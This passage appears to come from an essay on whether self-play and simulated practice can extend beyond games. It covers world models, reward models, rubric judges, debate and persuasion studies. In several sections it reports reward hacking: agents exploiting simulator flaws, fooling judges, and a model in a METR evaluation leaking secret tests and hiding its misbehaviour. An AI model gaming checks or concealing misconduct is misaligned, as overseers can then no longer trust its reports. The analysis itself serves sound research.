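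If each attempt were instead a one-hour experiment, such as a chemical reaction in a flask, 4.9 million attempts run one after another would take about 560 years.

| One attempt takes | 4.9 million attempts in sequence | Attempts running at once to finish in three days |
|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds (a training game of Go) | 12 years | 1,500 |
| One hour | 560 years | 68,000 |
| One day | 13,400 years | 1.6 million |
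| Six months | 2.5 million years | Impossible |

Running experiments in parallel saves time but not money. A thousand automated laboratory benches could finish the 4.9 million one-hour experiments in under seven months, but at $100 each, the experiments would still cost $490 million, whereas a Go game uses only a little electricity and chip time.

Running attempts in parallel doesn't shorten any single attempt, and the program has to learn from one batch before it can make better attempts. MuZero trained for a million steps and updated the network that played its games every 1,000 steps, so about 1,000 successive versions played the games it learned from. If each version had to wait for a batch of one-hour experiments, the waiting would total about six weeks. With six-month clinical trials, it would total 500 years, however many patients took part at once.

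These figures hold only if a learner in another field needs as many attempts as AlphaGo Zero, and it might need far fewer. The main version of MuZero trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or over ten years of play at normal speed. A second version trained on 200 million frames, or 39 days, and partly made up for the difference by searching old recordings again with its latest network. Its median score was 731% of a human tester's, against 2,041% for the main version. In 2021, a successor called EfficientZero had a median score slightly above human level on 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each.

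A thousandfold saving would cut the one-hour experiments to 4,900, which a single bench could finish in under seven months. The 560-year figure is therefore a reason to be wary of copying AlphaGo Zero's method directly, but it doesn't show that learning by experiment is hopeless. However, the saving came from Atari, where a program gets points within seconds in most games, and it was achieved by studying each recorded attempt more thoroughly, which can't reveal how a drug behaves at a dose nobody has tried.

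### AlphaFold and the data that people measured

Protein folding can be simulated, but only slowly. The laws of physics determine how a chain of amino acids folds into its three-dimensional shape, so programs can calculate the forces between the atoms and move them accordingly. This method, called molecular dynamics, has to advance in steps of about two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). A protein that takes a millisecond to fold needs about 500 billion steps, each updating thousands of atoms. Even on supercomputers built for the purpose, this takes weeks or months for one small protein, and the formulas for the forces are only approximate.

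DeepMind therefore trained AlphaFold 2 on around 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years, mostly by firing X-rays at crystals. By a common estimate, replacing them would cost roughly $100,000 each, or about $17 billion in total. In the 2020 prediction contest, AlphaFold 2's median error for a protein's backbone was under one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom.

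Jumper and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained the system partly on its own predictions. An earlier version of the network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences of unknown shape. The researchers kept the predictions with the highest confidence and trained a new network on a mixture of three-quarters predictions and one-quarter measured structures. This improved accuracy, although the network was already very good when trained on measured structures alone.

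AlphaFold is thus much closer to AlphaGo, which began with human records, than to AlphaGo Zero. But while self-play can improve on an expert's opinion about which Go move works, measured protein structures are facts about nature that AlphaFold had no easy way to find out for itself. In fields that depend on such facts, a clever learning method can get more out of existing measurements, but someone still has to take new ones where those run out.

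### Practising inside a learned world

Developers can also try to build a simulator from data. They train a network to predict what happens next in an environment, then let an agent practise inside the predictions. This is more ambitious than MuZero's approach. MuZero's model may be wrong during a search, but the real game then provides the true position and, eventually, the true result. An agent that practises only inside a learned model never gets this correction.

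Ha and Schmidhuber showed in *World Models* (2018) how badly training in a learned simulation can go wrong. They trained a network to imitate a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, trained an agent to survive inside the imitation, and then put the agent in the real game. A setting called temperature controlled how random the imitation was.

| Temperature | Average survival in the learned world (time steps) | Average survival in the real game |
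|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent nearly always survived to the time limit in the learned world, but in the real game it did worse than a player moving at random, who lasted 210 steps. It had found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from throwing fireballs, which didn't work on the monsters in the real game. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made such flaws harder to exploit. The agent that did best in the real game had a mediocre training score, so a developer who looked only at training scores would have chosen a different one.

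Learned worlds have become much richer since then. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) present a Google DeepMind model of the same name that turns a written description into a scene that a user or an agent can move through, generated at 24 frames a second. Each frame depends on the frames before it and on the latest action, so small inaccuracies tend to build up. Genie 3 kept a scene largely consistent for a few minutes and could retain details that were out of view for about one minute. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list several other limits, including the narrow range of actions an agent can perform and the difficulty of modeling scenes with several independent characters.

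DeepMind then used Genie 3 as a training ground. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that sees the screen, operates a keyboard and mouse, and is built on one of Google's Gemini language models. One copy of Gemini sets it tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and another watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. The agent trains on its own scored attempts. After it practised in generated city scenes, its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of a separate set of tasks in generated natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

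This is evidence that practice in a learned world can teach skills that carry over to unfamiliar scenes. It doesn't show that they carry over to the physical world, because Genie 3 also generated the test landscapes, so any mistake it makes about how things move would appear in both the training and test scenes. The tasks also mostly involved walking to the right place, which depends less on exact physics than picking something up does. A model also did the scoring, which raises separate problems.

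SIMA 2 also needed to learn from human play before it could start practicing. Most of its training data came from people playing video games, and without that training the Gemini models succeeded at only 3% to 7% of the game tasks.

The SIMA Team also had the agent practise in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had not trained on. At first its scores counted as successful on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. Eventually they did on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. ASKA is a conventional game whose code computes the result of every action, so the agent had an exact simulator, as MuZero did, and lacked only the rules and the score.

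Google's next version, Genie 4, followed in October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, and handles collisions and air flow better. Genie 2, from late 2024, could remember a scene for only about 10 seconds, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025). Two minutes is long enough to fetch a cup but too short to cook a meal. DeepMind says that objects may change over longer sessions and that complex physical processes remain unsolved, according to news.at's *Genie 4*.

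The developers clearly intend simulated practice to carry over to the real world. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which a Gemini model split robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so that developers could rehearse a task before a robot attempted it. The same article says that the self-driving company Waymo has based a driving simulator on Genie 3. Neither project has a published measure of how much the simulated practice improved a real robot or car. TechRadar's opinion piece *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* warns that an AI trained on inaccurate physics may become very good at problems that don't exist outside the simulation, as the Doom agent did.

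### From simulation to a real drone

The clearest successes in moving from simulation to reality use hand-written physics models, corrected with a small amount of real data. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes Swift, a system trained to fly a small racing drone through a course of gates at high speed.

Swift first practised in a simulator for 100 million steps, which took about 50 minutes on one desktop computer. The team then flew the drone on the real course and recorded how its movements and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulator's predictions. They added these differences to the simulator and trained Swift for another 20 million steps. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and its fastest time beat the best human time by half a second.

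Swift's losses show where the simulator fell short. Swift lost four races by colliding with the other drone, four by hitting a gate, and two by being slower. It had not learned to recover from a crash, and it relied on the course looking much as it had in training. Human pilots coped better with crashes and with changes in how the course looked.

Flying suits this method because a few equations describe a drone in the air quite accurately. Touch is much harder to simulate. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The simulation randomly varied the cube's size, the friction and many other properties so that the hand could not depend on any one version of the physics. Raising the temperature in Doom served the same purpose. The real hand completed the hardest scrambles in 20% of attempts and scrambles needing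 about half as many turns in 60%, whereas a person following a written solution would rarely drop the cube.

### Where a usable simulator exists

Fields differ in how anyone can find out what an attempt leads to, and the cost varies enormously.

| Field | How to test an attempt | Typical time | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Run the program | Seconds to minutes | Whether people find it useful |
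| Digital circuits | Simulate the circuit | Minutes to days | Variations in manufacturing |
| Drone flight | Physics simulation with corrections from real flights | Much faster than real time | Crashes and changes in surroundings |
| Car and aircraft shapes | Simulate the air flow | Hours to days on many processors | Turbulence, which most simulations approximate |
| Protein folding | Molecular dynamics, or an experiment | Weeks to years | Small errors in the forces, if simulated |
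| Drug effects in patients | Clinical trial | Months to years | Rare or late side effects |
| Teaching, management, diplomacy | Try it with people | Days to years | What would have happened otherwise |

Software is the open domain closest to Go. A program can run in training on the same kind of computer that runs it for customers, so the practice is hardly a simulation. A test can also restore the files to their earlier state, which lets a search take moves back. Circuit design and parts of mechanical engineering are similar, although the most accurate simulations are slow enough that millions of attempts are expensive. Experiments on AI systems are also similar because they run on computers, but the large ones take far longer than a game of Go.

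Simulators of air flow and molecules are slow, approximate, or both. Developers can train a fast network to imitate a slow simulator, as they do for weather forecasting, and then have an agent practise on the copy. The copy can be no more accurate than the calculations it learned from, and an agent may exploit the copy's mistakes, as the Doom agent did. Someone therefore has to check the best results on the original simulator or in a laboratory.

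No comparable simulator exists for a patient's body over ten years, a school or a negotiation between governments. A language model can play the patient, pupil or diplomat, and this may be useful for rehearsal, but the model learned mostly from what people wrote. An agent that practises persuading it will learn what persuades the model, which may differ from what persuades people. Ineffable Intelligence plans a system that would learn everything in an artificial world. It would have to solve this problem for every skill that involves people, or include real people in the training.

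## Whether success can be scored where no rulebook defines it

A simulator shows what happens after an action, but learning also requires a way to score the outcome. In Go, the rules gave an exact and final result with almost no computation, and a program couldn't earn the +1 reward without winning.

A legal opinion or a lesson plan has no equivalent of the rules that decide who won a game of chess. Developers have tried four substitutes: a network trained on people's preferences, a language model that marks answers against written criteria, a debate between two models, and measurements of real-world results. The hardest part is designing a reward that a model can't earn without succeeding, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including behavior nobody intended.

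### Reward models trained on preferences

Few people can mark essays out of 100 consistently, but most can say which of two essays they prefer. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same request, record the choice, and train a network called a *reward model* to give each answer a score r that predicts such choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

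If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of new answers without further human judgments, and reinforcement learning uses its scores as the reward.

A reward model's scores contain errors, so the highest-scoring of a thousand answers is probably good but also probably overrated. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how this problem grows with optimisation. They used one large reward model, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for people, trained smaller "proxy" models on its preferences, and then optimised answers against the proxies. At first the gold score rose, roughly with the square root of the distance between the optimised model and the original one. Beyond a certain distance it fell, even though the proxy score kept rising.

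K measures how much the optimisation has changed the model's probabilities. Drawing N answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest gives K = log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 for N = 100 and 8.0 for N = 8,192.

A natural remedy is to collect more preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this can help. Suppose that the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n random answers then beats the average by at most about σ√(2 log n). A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and reveals nothing about the rest, so it can't help anyone pick an answer better than the best of those 2M. This gives the bound

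gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. The gain therefore grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of M.

Their experiments support this. They trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and looked for the highest gold score each proxy could reach. With the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and multiplying the data by 500 again would add 22%. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well and would give somewhat larger gains, but returns diminish steeply under either formula.

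The gold model in these experiments was a network, and the optimisation mostly chose among ready-made answers, so results with real people and full training may differ. But there is a fairly clear problem with using preferences to get around the data shortage, since preferences are human data too and each additional batch helps less than the last. AlphaGo Zero's games could all be scored by the rules of Go, as reliably at the end of training as at the start, without any additional human work.

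### Marking against written criteria

A reward model that gives a single score for overall quality has to infer what quality means. Developers can instead write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and have a language model decide which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third gets 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a question with a checkable answer as a special case, where the rubric has one criterion that code can test. Rubrics extend the same kind of training to medicine, science and other fields where good answers have several qualities.

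The model that does the marking is the weak point. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong marker. Three leading models from different companies marked the same answers as a reference, but their marks were not used in training. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the marker had just begun to credit was rejected by all three reference models.

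| | Weak marker (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong marker (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference models before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited criteria that the reference models rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Newly credited criteria that they rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
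| Best score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | 0.293, followed by a decline | 0.316, at the end of training |

Before training, one marker agreed with the reference models on four criteria out of five, but by the end most of the new credits it gave were wrong. Training had moved the model towards answers the marker misjudged. In a third of the 53,447 wrong credits, a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In another fifth, the answer was only on the right topic. The strong marker made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

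Better grading doesn't help when the rubric leaves something out. In a case reported in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular statements, and the model learned to write longer answers packed with claims. These were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery and self-praise among other known ways to please such judges.

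Developers can catch a model learning to please its training judge by having a second, stronger judge score the same answers throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why the trend in the scores is more informative than the size of the gap between them. If one judge is merely more generous, the gap stays constant. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is learning to please the training judge. The method requires a stronger judge, which a company training the world's most capable model may not have.

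### J-Zero and a judge that trains itself

A fixed judge also limits how far training can go. Once a model's answers differ only in ways that the judge can't detect, the scores no longer help the model improve. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tries to lift this limit by training the judge along with the model.

In J-Zero, a Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them and a Judge scores the answers. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver scores badly and a penalty for writing near-identical tasks. The Solver then trains on the tasks where its scores vary most, since these are neither too hard nor too easy.

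Training the Judge requires pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The Judge's own scores can't supply them, because it would only learn to repeat its mistakes. Chu and colleagues instead rank the answers by how the system produced them:

1. **Solver over Challenger.** Both answer the same task. The Solver has practised answering, while the Challenger has practised only writing difficult tasks, so the method assumes that the Solver's answer is better.
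2. **Divided over direct.** The Challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results. The method assumes that this beats the Solver's direct answer. This is Christiano's capability amplification, used here to train a judge.

To test these assumptions, Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, to compare the answers in each pair. Its choices matched the first assumption in 87.9% of cases at the start and in about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. They matched the second in 21.1% of cases in the first round, more than 50% in the fourth, and 70% to 80% later. Labels based on the second assumption made up half of the Judge's training data. If Claude was right, nearly four-fifths of them were wrong in the first round.

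The method still worked. The table compares it with R-Zero, an earlier method that rewards the answer most of the model's own attempts agree on. Each figure is an average over several benchmarks.

| Starting model | Tasks | Before training | R-Zero | J-Zero with a fixed Judge | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (base model) | Checkable | 44.9 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| | Open-ended | 9.6 | 12.7 | 16.4 | 20.8 |
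| Qwen3-8B (base model) | Checkable | 50.7 | 55.0 | Not reported | 58.6 |
| | Open-ended | 13.2 | 15.5 | Not reported | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Checkable | 44.1 | 44.9 | Not reported | 46.0 |
| | Open-ended | 17.0 | 17.1 | Not reported | 17.3 |

Chu and colleagues report a headline gain of 8.0 points over earlier methods on open-ended tasks, averaged over the two Qwen models. For the Llama model, the gain over R-Zero is 0.27 points. The Llama model had already learned to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen models were base models, trained only to predict text. Two-thirds of the smaller Qwen model's improvement on open-ended tasks came from one benchmark of general requests, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 6% to 29%. Much of the headline gain may therefore come from teaching a text predictor to behave like an assistant, which is a familiar and fairly easy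 step. The Llama model is also smaller and from a different family, so one comparison can't prove this.

The "zero data" in the paper's title also needs qualifying, because the Judge began as an existing reward model trained on preferences that people had helped to curate. With that Judge fixed, the smaller Qwen model already achieved 6.8 points of its 11.2-point gain on open-ended tasks. Other language models scored those benchmarks, and they may share some of the Judge's preferences.

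There is, however, independent evidence that the Judge improved. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test for reward models, rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hardest pairs, in which the better answer is written in the plainer style. J-Zero also kept improving for all ten rounds of the experiment, while R-Zero peaked after two. So the way a system produces two answers can carry information about which is better, and a judge can learn from it. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a model that generates both its own tasks and its own feedback still needs information from outside. J-Zero got most of its outside information from its starting models.

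### Debate

Nobody has to score individual moves in a game of Go, because a good opponent punishes the bad ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using an opponent to expose bad answers to questions as well. Two copies of a model take opposite sides of a question and make short statements in turn. A person then decides which side gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the copies can train by self-play. Irving and colleagues hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, in which case honest arguments would win and training would favour them.

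Debate is closely comparable to Go. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that any two-player zero-sum game can be seen as a debate about who is winning. It also acknowledges that few other problems come in that form. Debate is an attempt to put those other problems into the form of a game.

Irving and colleagues back the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can settle questions in a class called NP, which have short proofs that are quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. If both sides argue perfectly, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger. Whether the first player can force a win in a long board game typically belongs to this class. A full proof would have to cover every possible reply, but two expert players will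 follow just the most critical line, and the judge only has to check the final position.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a program as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. Two agents argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But the agents could only choose which pixels to show and couldn't alter them, whereas a debater who uses words can make up facts.

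Recent experiments with language models are less encouraging, though debate still helped human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. Each judge chose between two statements, one true and one false, before and after reading a debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

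That is an improvement, but tossing a coin would have scored 50%. A reward that is wrong more than 40% of the time is very noisy, although training on many judgements can average out the errors if they are random. When several people voted and their votes were weighted, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a case among themselves, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

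These experiments tested judges on fixed debates. Training the debaters is a harder test of a judge, because they learn what persuades it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran such a test at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems with known answers. They used the answers to measure accuracy but not to train the debaters. One copy of a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, Alice, solved a problem, and another, Bob, criticised the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.

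Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising during training while her accuracy peaked and then fell, because she was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With Bob, the judge remained about as reliable as at the start, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. Alice's peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when trained with an answer checker, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the extra two points, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Some of the stability may come from slower training, since Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, but slower training alone wouldn't obviously raise the peak.

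The success depended on the researchers limiting Bob's criticisms to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, his criticisms grew longer and longer and he won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. The limit prevented this, but it also stopped him from explaining complicated errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default. They also describe a similar experiment by another group, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

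*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The debaters then supply evidence, much as the agents did by revealing pixels. The gains are smaller when the judge already has all the information it needs but isn't capable enough to use it, which is the usual situation when a weaker system judges a stronger one.

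### Results measured in the world

All of these methods ultimately rely on the opinion of a person or a model. Silver and Sutton want to replace opinions with measured results, and a recent experiment shows that even persuasion, a task made entirely of language, can be scored without a judge. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for years. About 2,900 participants each had a text conversation, typically ten minutes long, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

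On average, people who had talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more than a control group that had chatted about something else, and people who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude had instructions to present concrete facts about what donations achieve, but the researchers hadn't trained it on the donations. The study shows that donations can be used to score persuasion and that a language model can do well on that score, but it didn't test how much a model would improve by practising on it.

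A large AI company could afford such practice. If each participant earned £12 an hour, the rate that the study paid its amateur persuaders, a ten-minute conversation would cost £2, plus a bonus of up to £1. Holding as many conversations as AlphaGo Zero played practice games, 4.9 million, would cost £10 million to £15 million. Finding that many willing participants might be harder.

The score is also noisy. Across about 2,500 conversations in total, the difference between Claude and the fundraisers was 14.7 pence, give or take 3.4. To measure the difference between two versions of a model to within a penny, a developer would need roughly twelve times as many conversations, or about 30,000.

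A more serious problem is that the score would probably reward inaccurate claims. In the same paper's experiments on political opinions, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders. The number of accurate claims alone explained 75%. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims. A model trained to persuade people would therefore probably learn to make more claims whether or not they were true, and the people providing the reward wouldn't notice. The fundraising score counts real money, so the model can't fake the score, but it can raise the money dishonestly.

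The timing of the measurement matters too. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect. In the experiments on political opinions, which used models from several companies, the AI systems' effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. A charity that wants loyal supporters would train on the wrong measure if it counted same-day donations, but waiting months for the right one would make learning extremely slow.

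The opinion experiments also bear on the argument that imitation can't take a system far beyond its human examples. AI systems beat champion debaters, and coaching the debaters didn't close the gap. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human typing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI seems to have won by delivering more information in the same time. A system can evidently exceed people at some tasks just by doing what they do much faster, without finding any new strategy.

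### When the model cheats on the test

Tests come closer to the rules of Go than any of these substitutes, because a program can run them without human judgment, but passing them doesn't guarantee success. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

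| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. A time horizon is a measurement, not a reward, but a developer who trains a model on test results must also decide whether cheating counts as success. The choice matters much more in training, because any cheating that counts as success becomes more likely. METR also reports, partly from incidents that OpenAI shared with it, that the model sometimes cheated and hid its misbehaviour.

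AlphaZero could not tamper with its own scoring, because it could only place a stone or move a piece and had no access to the program that decided who had won. A coding agent often works on the same computer as the files that define success, and it may be able to read or change them. Developers can move the tests elsewhere and block the tricks they know about. To catch other tricks, someone has to look at how the model passed and judge whether it did so legitimately, which automatic tests were meant to make unnecessary.

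## What self-play does outside two-player games with a winner

AlphaZero could learn by playing both sides because Go, chess and shogi are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In games with more players, or games where players can gain by cooperating, a program can play very well with copies of itself and badly with anyone else.

### A strategy that nobody can exploit

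John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a *value*, v:

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

Here x and y are the two players' strategies, which may include choosing at random, and u is the first player's average payoff. The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee against any opponent. The right side is the lowest average payoff to which the opponent can hold the first player. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0, and a player guarantees it by choosing each option with probability 1/3. No opponent can beat this strategy on average, but it doesn't exploit weak opponents either. Against someone who always plays rock, it wins, draws and loses equally often.

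When both players use such strategies, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A game may have many equilibria, but in a two-player zero-sum game, a player's strategy from any of them guarantees at least the game's value. A program that has found such an equilibrium doesn't need to know who its opponents will be or how people usually play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory.

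### Going in circles, and choosing a side of the road

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its latest version. If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 learns to play paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Each version always beats the previous one, so a developer who checks only that will see constant progress, even though version 4 is identical to version 1. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) call a game with such cycles non-transitive in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. *Inverse* quotes DeepMind's description of an agent "chasing its tail".

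A common remedy, *fictitious play*, trains each version against all the earlier ones. Version 3 then faces rock half the time and paper half the time. Paper wins half its games and draws the rest, while scissors wins half and loses half, so version 3 plays paper too. Version 4 faces one rock and two papers, so scissors now does as well as paper. Over many versions, the shares of rock, paper and scissors approach a third each. A player who picks one of the versions at random before each game is then hard to beat, even though each version alone is easy to beat.

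Suppose two programs drive towards each other, and each must choose a side of the road. Both get +1 if they keep to the same side, and −1 if they crash. If a program trains against itself and happens to start with a 55% chance of choosing the left, it earns +0.1 on average by driving on the left and −0.1 on the right. Training strengthens this preference until the program always drives on the left and scores +1. Another run of the same training may end on the right, and programs from the two runs will then crash every time they meet. More training won't help, because each program already plays perfectly with itself.

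A guaranteed minimum is not much use here either. The safest strategy against an unknown driver is to choose a side at random, which causes a crash half the time. The program needs data on which side other drivers use, and a single recording of human traffic would provide it.

### StarCraft and Dota

In StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build armies and fight, strategies form cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. An early attack may beat investment in growth, a solid defence may beat the early attack, and growth may beat the defence. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating nearly a million human games, according to Scientific American. Packt Hub quotes the researchers as saying that imitation alone produced a network better than 84% of active players.

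*AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes the *league* in which DeepMind then trained AlphaStar. The league's main agents learned to beat every agent in it. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. An exploiter didn't have to play well in general, as long as it found a weakness. The main agents practised against the strategies exploiters found, which made them less likely to forget how to counter old ones. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that each agent gained up to 200 years of playing experience in 14 days. The final version outranked 99.8% of ranked human players.

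AlphaStar's training started from the human games, and in later training it lost reward for straying from human play. DeepMind also gave the network summaries of strategies from those games, such as the order in which a player had constructed buildings, so that it would keep practising a variety of them. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that agents trained without human data did far worse. DeepMind wrote that without prior knowledge even the league would have had "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

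AlphaStar could choose from up to 10^26 actions at each step, compared with 362 in Go, and an untrained program acting at random will almost never assemble a useful army. The human games may therefore have helped mainly by sparing AlphaStar this random search, in which case a better way of exploring could replace them. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an independent attempt at the same method with less computing power, found another problem, that the range of strategies in its league shrank badly within five days. Its program, which played one of the game's three races, still won 11 of 12 games against two Grandmaster players.

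OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, without human games. Because teammates shared all their information, Bakhtin and colleagues count the game as equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game. OpenAI Five played about a fifth of its practice games against older versions of itself, to prevent cycles. OpenAI's designers used the reward to supply much of what AlphaStar learned from human games. The program got points for gold, experience, kills and damage to enemy buildings as well as for winning. In a simpler one-against-one version, OpenAI tried rewarding only wins and losses. The program then learned about ten times more slowly and reached semi-professional level, well below OpenAI's best bot for that version.

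The designers' knowledge sped up OpenAI Five's learning and probably made it stronger, but the program could learn a good deal without it. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions two games to none.

### Diplomacy with and without human games

The board game Diplomacy is the clearest test of strategy among several players. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and the first to control 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, and players can rarely make progress without such help. Most researchers use the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

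In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play, starting from random play. They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, in which a player may have more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn. DORA found good actions by making small changes to orders it already rated highly. Over 26 games against top players of this version, it averaged a score of 87%, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. Human data therefore isn't always necessary, even when the number of possible actions is huge.

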